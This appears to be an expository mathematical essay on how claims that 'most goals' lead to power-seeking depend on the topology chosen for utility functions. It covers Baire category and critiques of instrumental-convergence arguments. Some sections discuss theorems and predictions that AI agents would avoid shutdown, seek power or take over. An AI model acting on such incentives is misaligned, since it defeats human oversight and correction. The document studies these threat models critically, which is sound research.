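# How Claims About Most Goals Depend on the Topology Placed on Utility Functions

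## What it means for a property to hold of most goals

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Researchers who study AI risk describe the goals of AI systems in the same way, and some of their arguments rest on the claim that most possible goals would lead a capable agent to do something dangerous, such as gathering power for itself. That claim needs an exact definition of "most". When there are infinitely many goals, "most" can be defined in several ways, which do not always give the same answer.

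One definition of "most goals" comes from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness and limits. Under this definition, a property holds of most goals when the goals without it form a set that is negligible in a precise sense introduced by the French mathematician René Baire. Whether a set is negligible in this sense depends on which goals count as close to one another.

### Goals as points in a space

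Suppose an agent can face only two outcomes. Its utility function is then a pair of numbers, and if both lie between 0 and 1, the pair is a point in a square. Every possible goal is a point in that square, and a property of goals is a region of it. For example, the goals that rank outcome 1 above outcome 2 fill the triangle on one side of the diagonal. With three outcomes, the square becomes a cube. Closeness causes no trouble in either case, because all the usual ways of measuring distance give the same answer about which points a sequence approaches.

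Now suppose the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3, .... A goal is an infinite list of numbers u(1), u(2), u(3), ..., each between 0 and 1, and the space of goals is the set of all such lists. The list with 1/2 in every place is the goal of an agent that does not care what happens. If u(n) = 1/n, the agent likes outcome 1 most and each later outcome less. If u(n) = 1 − 1/n, the agent prefers every outcome to the one before it, so it has no best outcome. Keeping the numbers between 0 and 1 loses little generality, since rescaling a bounded utility function to fit that range does not change the agent's choices. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the same range in a formal treatment of the claim that most goals favour seeking power.

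### Open, dense, meager and residual sets

On the real line, a set is *open* if each of its points has an interval around it, however short, that lies wholly inside the set. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 form an open set. Even 0.999 qualifies, since the interval from 0.998 to 0.9995 contains it and stays inside the set. If the endpoint 1 is added, the set is no longer open, because every interval around 1 contains numbers greater than 1.

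A *topology* on a space is a choice of which sets are open. Any choice is allowed as long as the empty set and the whole space are open, any union of open sets is open, and the overlap of any finite number of open sets is open. Here, a *neighbourhood* of a point means an open set that contains it. A set is *closed* if the points outside it form an open set, and the *closure* of a set consists of its points and all points arbitrarily close to it.

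A set is *dense* if every non-empty open set contains at least one of its points. The rational numbers (the fractions) are dense in the real line because every open interval contains one, but the integers are not, since none lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

A set is *nowhere dense* if its closure contains no non-empty open set. The integers, for example, are nowhere dense in the real line. An equivalent condition, often easier to use, is that every non-empty open set contains a non-empty open subset with no points in the given set (Tserunyan, 2022, *Introduction to Descriptive Set Theory*). A nowhere dense set can still have a great many members. The Cantor set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing the open middle third, then the open middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. It has as many points as the real line, but it is nowhere dense because it is closed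 and contains no interval.

A set is *meager*, which is Baire's notion of negligible, if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. The rationals are meager because there are countably many of them and each one by itself is nowhere dense. They are also dense in the real numbers, meaning that they come arbitrarily close to every real number. A dense set can therefore be negligible, so a proof that goals of some kind are dense does not show that there are many of them.

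A *residual* set is one whose complement is meager. For example, the irrational numbers are residual in the real line. A property is *generic* if the points that have it form a residual set. Many sets, such as the set of positive numbers, are neither meager nor residual, so a property that is not generic need not be exceptional.

Proofs about generic properties rely mainly on two facts. First, a set is residual exactly when it contains the intersection of countably many open dense sets. Second, a countable union of meager sets is meager, so if countably many properties are each generic, having all of them at once is generic too. This can fail for uncountably many properties. For each real number r, being different from r is a generic property of real numbers, but no real number has all of these properties.

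### The Baire category theorem

Calling meager sets negligible makes sense only if the whole space is not meager. The rationals, taken as a space in their own right, are meager because each single point is nowhere dense and the space is a countable union of single points. Every set of rationals is therefore both meager and residual in this space. Being greater than 5 and being less than 5 are then both generic properties of rational numbers, so calling a property generic is uninformative here.

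A *Baire space* is a space in which no non-empty open set is meager. Equivalently, as Tserunyan notes, every residual set is dense. A space can fail this condition in only one part. An example is the space made up of the rationals between 0 and 1 and all the real numbers between 2 and 3. In that space a property can be generic even though no point of the rational part has it, so a claim that a property is generic gives no information about the rational part.

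Every space whose topology comes from a complete metric is a Baire space, by the Baire category theorem. A metric (a rule for distances) is *complete* if every sequence whose terms eventually all become arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. The ordinary distance on the rationals is not complete, because the sequence 3, 3.1, 3.14, 3.141 and so on meets this condition but its limit, π, is not rational.

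For the proof, let U₁, U₂, U₃, ... be dense open sets and let W be any non-empty open set. It is enough to find a point of W that lies in every Uₖ.

1. U₁ is dense, so it meets W. The overlap is open, so it has room for a closed ball B₁ of radius less than 1 (all the points within that distance of some centre).
2. U₂ is dense, so it meets the inside of B₁. The overlap has room for a closed ball B₂ of radius less than 1/2.
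3. Continue in this way, putting Bₖ inside both Bₖ₋₁ and Uₖ, with radius less than 1/k.
4. The centres of the balls crowd together, because from the k-th onward they all lie in Bₖ. By completeness they have a limit.
5. Each ball is closed, so the limit lies in every Bₖ, and hence in W and in every Uₖ.

Without completeness, the balls could close in on a hole. In the rationals that is just what they do.

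### Two ways for goals to be close

There are two standard topologies on the space of goals, and the difference between them comes down to what a neighbourhood looks like.

In the *pointwise topology*, closeness means approximate agreement on some finite list of outcomes. A basic neighbourhood of a goal u is defined by finitely many outcomes and a margin ε > 0. It contains every goal v with |u(n) − v(n)| < ε at each chosen outcome, and v is unrestricted at all other outcomes. For example, suppose u is the indifferent goal, which assigns 1/2 to every outcome, and the neighbourhood is defined by outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with a margin of 0.01. It contains a goal that assigns 0.5 to the first three outcomes, 1 to outcome 4 and 0 to every later outcome. This goal strongly favours outcome 4, but it is in the neighbourhood because it agrees with u on the three chosen outcomes. A longer finite list or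 a smaller margin would still leave goals unrestricted at outcomes not on the list.

The pointwise topology also comes from a distance. Applied to two goals u and v, Tserunyan's distance is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ|u(n) − v(n)| over all outcomes n, so a disagreement about a late outcome adds little to it. Two goals that agree on the first ten outcomes are at most 1/1024 apart, however much they differ on the rest. A later section discusses this weighting of remote outcomes.

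In the *uniform topology*, two goals are close if they differ by less than a fixed amount at every outcome. The distance between u and v is the supremum of |u(n) − v(n)| over all n, meaning the smallest number that none of the differences exceeds. A neighbourhood of the indifferent goal with radius 0.01 contains only goals whose values lie between 0.49 and 0.51 at every outcome. *Arbitrary products* (Khatchatourian, 2018) compares such a neighbourhood to a tube around the graph of u, but adds that the likeness is not exact. For example, if the differences approach 0.01 as n grows without ever reaching it, v stays inside the tube at every outcome, but its distance from u is exactly 0.01, so it falls outside the neighbourhood.

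The uniform topology is *finer* than the pointwise one. Every set that is open pointwise is also open uniformly, and some sets are open only uniformly. To prove the first claim, suppose a goal u lies in a pointwise open set. The set then contains every goal within some margin ε of u at each outcome on some finite list. Any goal within ε of u at every outcome meets this condition, so the set also contains the uniform neighbourhood of u with radius ε. The uniform neighbourhood of u with radius 1/4 proves the second claim. For any finite list and margin, we can choose an outcome n that is not on the list and change u(n) to 0 or 1, whichever is further away. The new goal agrees with u on the list but differs from it by at least 1/2 at n. No pointwise neighbourhood of u therefore fits inside the uniform one, so the uniform neighbourhood is not open pointwise.

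Khatchatourian uses a sequence of goals that shows the difference between pointwise and uniform convergence. The n-th goal assigns 1 to outcome n and 0 to every other outcome. As n grows, these goals converge pointwise to the goal that is 0 everywhere, because outcome k has value 0 under every goal after the k-th. They have no uniform limit, because each one is at distance 1 from the zero goal, the largest possible distance between two goals.

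"Generic" is a meaningful term under both topologies. Khatchatourian proves that both metrics are complete on the space of all real sequences, using |u(n) − v(n)|/n in place of the weights above for the pointwise case. Goals are the sequences with values between 0 and 1, which form a closed subset of that space in either topology. The space of goals is therefore also complete under both metrics, so the Baire category theorem applies to both.

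Of the pointwise and uniform topologies, only the pointwise topology is Polish. A topology is *Polish* if it comes from a complete metric and is *separable*, meaning that some countable set is dense in the space. The pointwise topology is separable because the goals with rational values that are 0 from some outcome onward form a countable set, and these goals can match any goal as closely as desired on any finite list of outcomes. The uniform topology is not separable. For each set of outcomes, consider the goal that gives 1 to its members and 0 to the rest. There are uncountably many of these goals, and any two are at distance 1, so the neighbourhoods of radius 1/2 around them never overlap. A dense set must have a point in each neighbourhood, so it cannot be countable.

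A generic goal is never indifferent between two outcomes. A goal is *tied* if it gives two different outcomes the same value. For a fixed pair of outcomes i and j, the goals with u(i) = u(j) form a closed set, because if u(i) and u(j) differ, they still differ after any small enough change to u. The set contains no non-empty open set, because a tiny change to u(i) breaks the tie. It is therefore nowhere dense in both topologies. There are only countably many pairs of outcomes, so the set of tied goals is meager.

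Ties are also negligible in the probabilistic sense. If an agent's utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of any tie is zero. But Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, in *Prevalence*, collect cases in which a set is large in the topological sense and negligible in the probabilistic sense, or the reverse. One case uses binary digits. Let Uₙ contain the numbers between 0 and 1 whose digits from place n + 1 to place 2n are all 0, except those whose digits are all 0 after place n. The total length of Uₙ is 2⁻ⁿ. The numbers that belong to at least one Uₙ with n greater than m form a dense open set of length less than 2⁻ᵐ. The numbers that belong to infinitely many of the Uₙ therefore form a residual set of length zero. Having a value u(1) in this set is generic in both topologies, but the random draws produce such a goal with probability zero. A probabilistic "most" also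 requires a choice of distribution, which Tarsney makes through general conditions, including symmetry under permutations. A topological "most" requires a choice of open sets instead. Counting goals is even less informative, because a nowhere dense subset of the line, such as the Cantor set, can have as many points as the line itself.

### Changing the topology

The uniform topology has more open sets than the pointwise topology, which affects residual sets in two opposing ways. A residual set must contain the intersection of countably many open dense sets. Adding open sets gives more candidates for that intersection, but it also makes density harder to satisfy, because a dense set must meet every non-empty open set. The definitions alone do not determine which effect dominates.

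The goals that give 0 to every outcome from some point onward are dense in the pointwise topology, since one can copy any goal on a finite list of outcomes and put 0 everywhere later. They are not dense in the uniform topology, since each is at least 1/2 away from the indifferent goal. But they are meager in both topologies, so under either one, most goals are not of this kind. For each k, the goals that are 0 after outcome k form a closed set, and an arbitrarily small change at outcome k + 1 takes a goal out of it.

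In other parts of mathematics, changing the topology on a set can change whether a property is generic. *On typical properties of Hilbert space operators* (Eisner and Mátrai, 2010) studies contractions, the linear maps that never lengthen a vector, on an infinite-dimensional space. Several topologies make the set of all contractions a Baire space. In the weak topology, a generic contraction is unitary, which means it is reversible and preserves the length of every vector. In the strong topology, a generic contraction is, up to a change of coordinates, a single map that deletes the first entry of an infinite sequence of vectors and moves the rest up one place. That map sends many non-zero vectors to zero, so it is not unitary. The unitary maps are therefore residual in the weak topology and meager in the strong topology.

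Such reversals are not inevitable. Grivaux, Matheron and Menet (2022), in *Generic properties of ℓp-contractions and similar operator topologies*, show that on some closely related spaces the weak topology, the strong topology and a range of others have the same residual sets. They also remark that none of the natural candidates is clearly "more natural" than the rest, so naturalness cannot settle which topology to use where the candidates disagree.

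Goals can likewise be given different topologies. Besides the pointwise and uniform topologies, some give less weight to remote outcomes, and others measure the closeness of two goals by regret, which is how much an agent loses, as judged by one goal, when it chooses according to the other. Even if most goals have a certain property under one of these topologies, most may not have it under another.

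## What AI risk arguments say about most goals

Arguments that most goals are dangerous usually either leave "most" informal or define it without topology. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a well-known informal version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, help an agent achieve "a wide range of final goals", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom also calls such aims useful for "almost any final goal". This is a stronger claim, because a wide range can still leave out a large share of goals.

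Bostrom imagines a space of all possible minds in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are "close neighbors". This assumes some notion of closeness, but Bostrom does not define a distance, and his orthogonality thesis as stated does not need one.

### Counting rearrangements of a goal

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published in 2021) made a claim of this kind precise. In its model, an agent moves between finitely many states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent maximises either the discounted sum of its rewards or their long-run average. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its numbers among the states. Most reward functions count as favouring one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first action as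 strictly favour the second.

Suppose an agent maximises long-run average reward, so only the state it ends up in matters. It can shut down, which leads to one final state, or continue, which lets it choose between two others. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, they can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of these, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining four, so most reward functions favour continuing.

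Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result. Roughly, one action is optimal for more goals than another if the options it leaves open include a copy of the options the other leaves open, once we relabel the states. Shutdown leaves only one option, so average-reward maximisers tend to avoid it.

The count gives every rearrangement the same weight, although some may be more likely than others in practice, according to a footnote. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, rearranging the states does not change the overall distribution, so the count implies that the favoured action is at least as likely to be optimal as its rival. In the shutdown example, continuing is optimal with probability 2/3 if the distribution is continuous.

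In the introduction to the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The thesis extends theorems about power-seeking to many decision procedures that are not optimal. It also gives lower bounds on how strong the tendency to seek power is, with a larger proportion of parameter settings leading to power-seeking as the power at stake grows.

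### Drawing goals at random

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* replaces the count with a random draw. There are finitely many outcomes, at least three, and an agent's utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Rearranging utilities among outcomes leaves the distribution unchanged, every region of positive volume has positive probability, and indifference among all outcomes has probability zero. Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Given two options, a random agent may be at least as likely to choose the first as the second, more likely to choose the first, or choose the first with probability one.

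In this framework, an agent's power depends on the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the first position. If the larger set also surrounds the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the first position with probability 1. This is because the larger set contains a lottery close to the agent's favourite in the smaller set, but with a little probability shifted from a worse outcome to a better one. Every agent that is not indifferent among all outcomes prefers this new lottery.

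Many pairs of options fit neither pattern, and for some of them the three conditions do not determine which option most goals favour. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two options. When there are ten outcomes, option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other nine equal probability. Option B lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and gives each of the others 1/12. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest gets 1 from A and 11/12 from B. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest gets 1/9 from A and 1/4 from B. A distribution that meets all three conditions can concentrate almost all its probability near goals of either kind, so which option most goals favour depends on the distribution.

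Other researchers also use probability. The philosopher Gallow tests instrumental convergence on agents with randomly selected desires. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) put a probability distribution on the reward function that represents a designer's preferences.

### Whether the theorems support claims of catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such theorems are too weak for the arguments that rely on them. Those arguments need what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain aims so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money is useful for most people's goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things.

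One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is that they concern shutdown and keeping options open, and that extending them to taking resources from everyone else is a conjecture. An agent that wants to be well placed to achieve its goals may want to save the whales.

Another objection is that the count depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave. Replacing shutdown with ten such states in the example above gives twelve final states. A harmless state then has the highest reward in ten twelfths of the arrangements, so most reward functions favour the harmless option. If real agents would behave this way, designers could easily fix the problem by adding harmless states. But if a sophisticated agent would instead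 value all the harmless states about equally, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour in the original problem too.

The last objection depends on how close the rearranged values are to the agent's own. An agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them, so Thorstad takes the count to be a claim about "nearby possible agents", whose values the agent could easily have had. But some rearrangements are not nearby. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those two values swapped. The swap changes each value by 101, so it is also large by ordinary measures of distance. Thorstad's point is about how agents acquire their values, which the theorems do not model. Turner and colleagues also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The objection does not refute their theorems, but it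 weakens the inference from what holds for most rearrangements to how a trained system is likely to behave.

### How the topological reading differs

The topological reading is one way to make the informal claim about most goals exact. Bostrom, Turner and colleagues, Tarsney and Thorstad do not define "most" by Baire category, and no published argument about AI risk appears to use a Baire-category premise.

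Turner and colleagues note in an appendix that the space of reward functions has its standard topology. The reward functions that give equal value to two different patterns of visits to states form a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the whole space. It has no interior and is convex, so they conclude that a continuous distribution gives it probability zero. The hyperplane is also closed, so it is nowhere dense. They do not conclude that it is nowhere dense, because their argument needs only the probability.

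Being generic is a much stronger requirement than holding for a majority. In the shutdown example, the goal that assigns 0.9 to shutdown and 0.2 and 0.3 to the other two final states favours shutdown, and so does every goal within 0.1 of it at each state. The goals that favour shutdown therefore include a non-empty open set, so they are not meager. This means that favouring continuing is not generic, even though continuing is optimal for two thirds of the rearrangements.

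Tarsney's strongest result has a topological counterpart. When one set of lotteries surrounds another, the only exceptions are the indifferent goals, which form the diagonal of a cube and are nowhere dense. Genericity is therefore a possible reading of Bostrom's "almost any final goal", but it is too strong a reading of "a wide range".

### Why finitely many outcomes hide the choice of topology

With finitely many outcomes, the usual ways of measuring distance all make the same properties generic. With two outcomes, for example, the goals u = (0.50, 0.50) and v = (0.53, 0.54) differ by 0.03 in the first utility and 0.04 in the second. The distance between them is 0.04 if measured by the larger difference, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 if measured in a straight line, and 0.07 if measured by the sum of the differences. For any two goals over two outcomes, the straight-line distance is at least the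 larger difference and at most √2 times it, while the sum is at least the larger difference and at most twice it. Goals that approach u by one measure therefore approach it by all three.

The same limits apply to neighbourhoods. A disc of radius 0.1 around u fits inside a square that extends 0.1 from u in each direction, and a square that extends 0.07 fits inside the disc. Every set that is open by one measure is therefore open by the other.

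Each of these distances comes from a *norm*, a rule for the size of a list of numbers. Only the list of zeros has size zero, doubling a list doubles its size, and the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. Conrad, in *Equivalence of Norms*, proves that all norms on a finite-dimensional real vector space have the same open sets, because each norm lies between two fixed positive multiples of any other. Whether a set is dense, nowhere dense or meager depends only on which sets are open, so the choice of norm doesn't affect whether a property is generic.

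The theorem covers only topologies that come from norms. If every set of goals is open, then only the empty set is meager, so a property is generic only if every goal has it. But that topology never treats two different goals as close, however similar they are.

With n outcomes, the sum of the differences between two goals can be as much as n times the largest difference. With infinitely many outcomes, no fixed multiple of the largest difference bounds the sum. For example, for each n there is a goal that gives 1/n to each of the first n outcomes and 0 to the rest. As n grows, the largest difference between this goal and the zero goal shrinks towards 0, but the sum of the differences is always 1, so these goals approach the zero goal if distance is the largest difference but not if it is the sum.

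### Where infinitely many outcomes come from

Some goals have no natural last outcome. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that calculates digits of π indefinitely, and a model of its results needs an outcome for every number of digits. Another of his examples is an AI that maximises the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. Physics may limit that number, but a modeller who does not know the limit would have to choose an arbitrary one to keep the list of outcomes finite.

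Continuous quantities give infinitely many outcomes even within a bounded range. Suppose an outcome is an amount of some resource between 0 and 1, and a goal is a continuous function of that amount. Conrad compares the zero function, which represents indifference, with one that rises to a peak of 1 and falls back to 0 between 0 and 1/n. The largest difference between them is 1 for every n, but the area between their graphs is 1/(2n), which is 0.01 when n is 50. An agent with the second goal cares only about a narrow range of amounts. For large n, its goal is close to indifference if we measure distance by area, but not if we measure it by the largest difference.

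An outcome can also be a whole history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of a learning agent, by giving utilities to entire sequences of actions and observations, which may be infinite. They treat two histories as close if they share a long beginning, and they prove that an optimal policy exists when utility is continuous in this sense. There is often no optimal policy for goals about *tail events*, which are events that no change to a finite part of the history can affect, such as pressing a button infinitely many times. Their topology applies to histories, so it does not by itself determine which utility functions are close.

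When there are infinitely many outcomes, counting rearrangements can also fail to show which action more goals favour. Suppose the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each goal in an orbit gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to all the others. One action lets the agent choose any outcome whose number is a multiple of ten, and another lets it choose any other outcome. Infinitely many goals favour each action, and we can pair the two groups off one to one, so each action has "at least as many" goals in its favour as the other.

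The choice of topology can make no difference even when there are infinitely many outcomes. Marklund and colleagues model preferences over infinite sequences drawn from a finite set of states, with a fixed discount factor γ. The value of a sequence is the discounted sum of its states' rewards, so one reward per state determines the whole preference. If two reward functions differ by at most d at any state, the values they give to a sequence differ by at most d/(1 − γ), which is 10d when γ is 0.9. These goals form a finite-dimensional space, on which the pointwise and uniform topologies are the same. The two topologies can differ only when goals can vary in infinitely many independent ways, such as when any bounded utility function on histories is allowed.

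If real agents face only finitely many distinguishable outcomes, the same properties are generic under every norm, but which goals are close can still depend greatly on the norm. Suppose there are a million outcomes, and one goal gives 1 to 9,999 of them and 0 to the rest, while another gives 0 to them all. The distance between these goals is less than 0.01 if we measure it by the average difference in utility, but it is 1, the maximum possible, if we measure it by the largest difference.

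## A property that is generic in one topology and exceptional in another

Among goals that assign values between 0 and 1 to infinitely many numbered outcomes, most have no best outcome in the pointwise topology, but most have at least one in the uniform topology. A *best outcome* is an outcome that no other outcome beats. An indifferent agent has infinitely many, since all its outcomes tie. The goal u(n) = 1 − 1/n has none, since each outcome is worse than the next.

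### Most goals have no best outcome in the pointwise topology

For each whole number m, let Aₘ be the set of goals that exceed 1 − 1/m at some outcome. For each outcome n, let Bₙ be the set of goals u with u(n) < 1.

1. Aₘ is open. If u(n) is greater than 1 − 1/m, the same holds for every goal close enough to u at outcome n.
2. Aₘ is dense. A pointwise neighbourhood restricts only finitely many outcomes. Take any goal in it and change the value of some other outcome to 1. The new goal is still in the neighbourhood, and it belongs to Aₘ.
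3. Bₙ is open and dense. A value below 1 stays below 1 after a small enough change, and an arbitrarily small reduction takes a value of 1 below 1.
4. A goal that belongs to every Aₘ has values as close to 1 as we like, and a goal that belongs to every Bₙ never has the value 1. If a goal belongs to all these sets, each outcome has a value below 1 and some other outcome has a higher value, so there is no best outcome.

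There are countably many of these sets, so their intersection is residual. Having no best outcome is therefore generic.

Goals with a best outcome are still dense, because they include every goal that is 0 from some outcome onward. They are both dense and meager, like the rationals in the real line.

This happens because a finite list of outcomes and their approximate values is always enough to show that a goal belongs to a pointwise open set. *Up or down at every integer* (2026) notes this for the special case in which every value is 0 or 1. Such a list can show that some outcome is worth more than 0.99, but it can never show that an outcome is best, because an unlisted outcome might be better.

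### Most goals have a best outcome in the uniform topology

The utility function u(n) = 1 − 1/n gives outcome 100 the value 0.99. If we raise that value to 1 and cap every other outcome at 0.99, the first 99 outcomes keep their values and each outcome after the hundredth loses less than 0.01. No value changes by more than 0.01, and the new goal has a best outcome, outcome 100.

Outcome 100 also remains the best after further small changes. In any goal within 0.004 of the new one, outcome 100 is worth at least 0.996 and every other outcome at most 0.994. So a ball of goals that all have outcome 100 as their best lies very close to a goal with no best outcome.

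The general proof finds such a ball near every goal. A goal has a *clear winner* if, for some d > 0, one outcome beats every other by at least d. The goals with a clear winner form an open set, since any goal within d/4 of such a goal has the same winner with a margin of at least d/2.

To prove that this set is dense, take any goal u and any t between 0 and 1. Let s be the supremum of u's values, and pick an outcome n with u(n) ≥ s − t/2. Multiply every value by 1 − t, then add t at outcome n only. The result is a goal v whose values still lie between 0 and 1 and differ from those of u by at most t. For any other outcome k,

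v(n) − v(k) = (1 − t)(u(n) − u(k)) + t ≥ −t/2 + t = t/2.

So v has a clear best outcome, and t can be as small as we like. Goals without a best outcome all lie outside an open dense set. The set of these goals is therefore nowhere dense, which is stronger than being meager.

Neither proof works in the other topology. The sets Aₘ are not all dense in the uniform topology. Goals within 0.1 of indifference never exceed 0.6, so none of them is in A₃, whose members must exceed 2/3 somewhere. The goals with a clear winner are dense in both topologies but open only in the uniform one. For example, a goal that gives 0.5 to outcome 1 and 0 to the rest has a clear winner, but every pointwise neighbourhood of it contains goals whose later values climb towards 1 without reaching it, and these have no clear winner.

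The uniform half has been published in a much more general form. In *Generic variational principles for supinf problems with constraints*, Gaumont, Kamburova and Revalski (2026) study problems in which one player maximises a payoff that another player then tries to minimise, and they obtain the case of a single maximiser as a corollary. They call a maximisation problem *well-posed* if it has exactly one solution and every sequence of options whose values approach the supremum converges to it. When outcomes are separate and numbered, this means having a clear winner. By the corollary, if the space of options contains a dense part with a complete metric, most bounded continuous functions on the space have a well-posed maximum. Here "most" is in the sense of Baire category, with the distance between two functions measured by their largest difference. Gaumont and colleagues credit this basic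 form to a 1989 paper by Čoban, Kenderov and Revalski.

The outcomes therefore do not need to be numbered. If an outcome can be any non-negative amount of some resource, then in the uniform topology most bounded continuous utility functions have a single best amount.

### Agents with no optimal policy

The list 1 − 1/n also appears in the theory of universal AI. In an example that Wyeth and Hutter label "Caution", an agent can take a certain action at any time step, and only the first time counts. Acting first at step t brings a reward of 1 − 1/t, with no discounting. Waiting one more step always brings a higher reward, but an agent that kept waiting would never act and would receive nothing, so no policy is optimal. Randomising does not help, since the expected reward is still below 1 and some fixed step brings more.

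Wyeth and Hutter define their agent as one that follows a policy of maximum value. No policy has maximum value for a goal like this one, so the definition selects no behaviour. Their continuity requirement excludes the goal, which is discontinuous only at the history in which the agent never acts. If the agent first acts at step t, its history matches that one up to then. As t grows, the matching part gets longer and the reward approaches 1, but never acting is worth 0. If never acting were worth 1, the utility function would be continuous and never acting would be optimal.

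The example is a bigger problem for the definition than for a practical agent. Acting at step 100 gives up less than 0.01 compared with any other policy. Changing the rewards by at most 0.01, as above, makes step 100 the unique best time to act. Discounting also restores an optimum. If we multiply the reward at step t by 0.9ᵗ, the best time to act is step 4, which yields about 0.492, compared with 0.486 at step 3 and 0.472 at step 5. Wyeth, in *AIXI with general utility functions*, calls the work an early conference paper without complete proofs and expects any safety application to come much later.

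Whether a best option exists also depends on which options the agent has. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) discusses a textbook problem with the same payoffs. In state i, an agent can stay for a reward of 1 − 1/i or move on to state i + 1 for no reward, and it wants the highest long-run average reward. A *stationary* policy depends only on the current state, so it either moves on forever, which averages 0, or settles in some state i, which averages 1 − 1/i. No stationary policy is optimal, because settling in a later state always gives a higher average. But an agent that remembers how long it has been in a state can stay i times in each state i before moving on. Its rewards are 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0 and so on, and their average tends to 1, so this policy is optimal.

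Memory does not always give the agent an optimal strategy. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem with only three states and no optimal strategy of any kind. Time comes in pairs of steps, and in each pair the agent takes a reward of 1 at either the odd step or the even one. The agent's evaluation gives no weight to any single step. Half of the weight lies on the odd steps. The other half lies on the even steps, arranged so that the multiples of 2 carry all of that half, as do the multiples of 4, of 8 and of every higher power of 2.

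The agent can therefore collect the whole even half by taking the even reward very rarely. If it does so in one pair out of 64, at the right steps, its payoff is 1 − 1/128, or about 0.992, and one pair out of 128 gives 1 − 1/256. If it never takes the even reward, its payoff drops to 1/2. Flesch and colleagues prove that no strategy reaches 1. They contrast this with Neyman's theorem, which guarantees an optimal stationary strategy in every finite problem if the evaluation satisfies the time value of money. Under this condition, a stream of rewards whose running total never falls behind another's must be worth at least as much.

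### Do most goals always want more?

Suppose that outcome n means controlling n units of some resource. If a goal has no best outcome, then for any amount the agent holds, some larger amount is better than everything up to that point, because the best of the first n outcomes is not best overall and whatever beats it must come later. The pointwise result then seems to imply that, for most goals, an agent would always want more, which resembles the claims about power-seeking in arguments about AI risk. The uniform result would equally imply that, for most goals, an agent would want a definite amount.

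The pointwise result supports much less than the phrase "always want more" suggests. In its plainest sense, the phrase means that an extra unit never makes things worse, so u(n) ≤ u(n + 1) for every n. The set of such goals is nowhere dense in both topologies. It is closed because each condition concerns only two outcomes. In the pointwise topology, we can leave the set by giving 1 to some remote outcome and 0 to the next. In the uniform topology, we can leave it with a tiny change to two late values. These are almost equal, because a non-decreasing sequence bounded by 1 converges, so the change can put them in the wrong order. For u(n) = 1 − 1/n, outcomes 100 and 101 differ by about 0.0001, and lowering the second by 0.001 is enough.

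In the pointwise topology, the values of a generic goal *cluster* at every number r from 0 to 1, meaning that infinitely many outcomes have values within any given margin of r. To prove this, fix a rational number q between 0 and 1, a margin 1/m and an outcome N. The goals with a value within 1/m of q at some outcome after N form an open set. This set is also dense, because every neighbourhood leaves some later outcome free to take the value q. There are countably many choices of q, m and N, so a generic goal belongs to all of these sets. Its values therefore cluster at every rational number between 0 and 1, and hence at every real number in that range.

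An agent with such a goal would rank infinitely many larger holdings near the top and infinitely many near the bottom. It might value 1,000 units at 0.98, 1,001 units at 0.003 and a million units at 0.4. "Always wants more" describes this agent poorly, because it wants particular amounts and having more is often much worse for it.

Goals whose values cluster everywhere are exceptional in the uniform topology. Rounding every value of a goal to the nearest multiple of 0.01 changes each value by at most 0.005. Any goal within 0.002 of the rounded one has all its values within 0.002 of a multiple of 0.01, so none lies strictly between 0.002 and 0.008, and the values do not cluster at 0.005. Finer rounding gives the same result inside any neighbourhood. With multiples of 1/k, each value changes by at most 1/(2k), and no goal within 1/(5k) of the rounded one has values that cluster at 1/(2k). Every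 non-empty open set therefore contains a smaller non-empty open set in which no goal has values that cluster everywhere, so the set of goals with this property is nowhere dense.

Rounding can also turn any goal into a nearby one whose values cluster at only finitely many numbers, but this does not show that most goals are like that. According to *Dense lineability and spaceability in certain subsets of ℓ∞* (2022), the bounded sequences with finitely many cluster points, those with countably many and those with as many as there are real numbers each contain all the nonzero members of a dense linear space. All three sets are therefore dense in the uniform topology, and they do not overlap if "countably many" means countably infinitely many.

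Whether a randomly drawn goal has a best outcome depends on the distribution. If we draw each value independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the values cluster everywhere in that range with probability 1 and the goal has no best outcome, which agrees with the pointwise topology. If we instead draw u(n) uniformly from 0 to 1/n, the values tend to 0 and the goal has a best outcome with probability 1.

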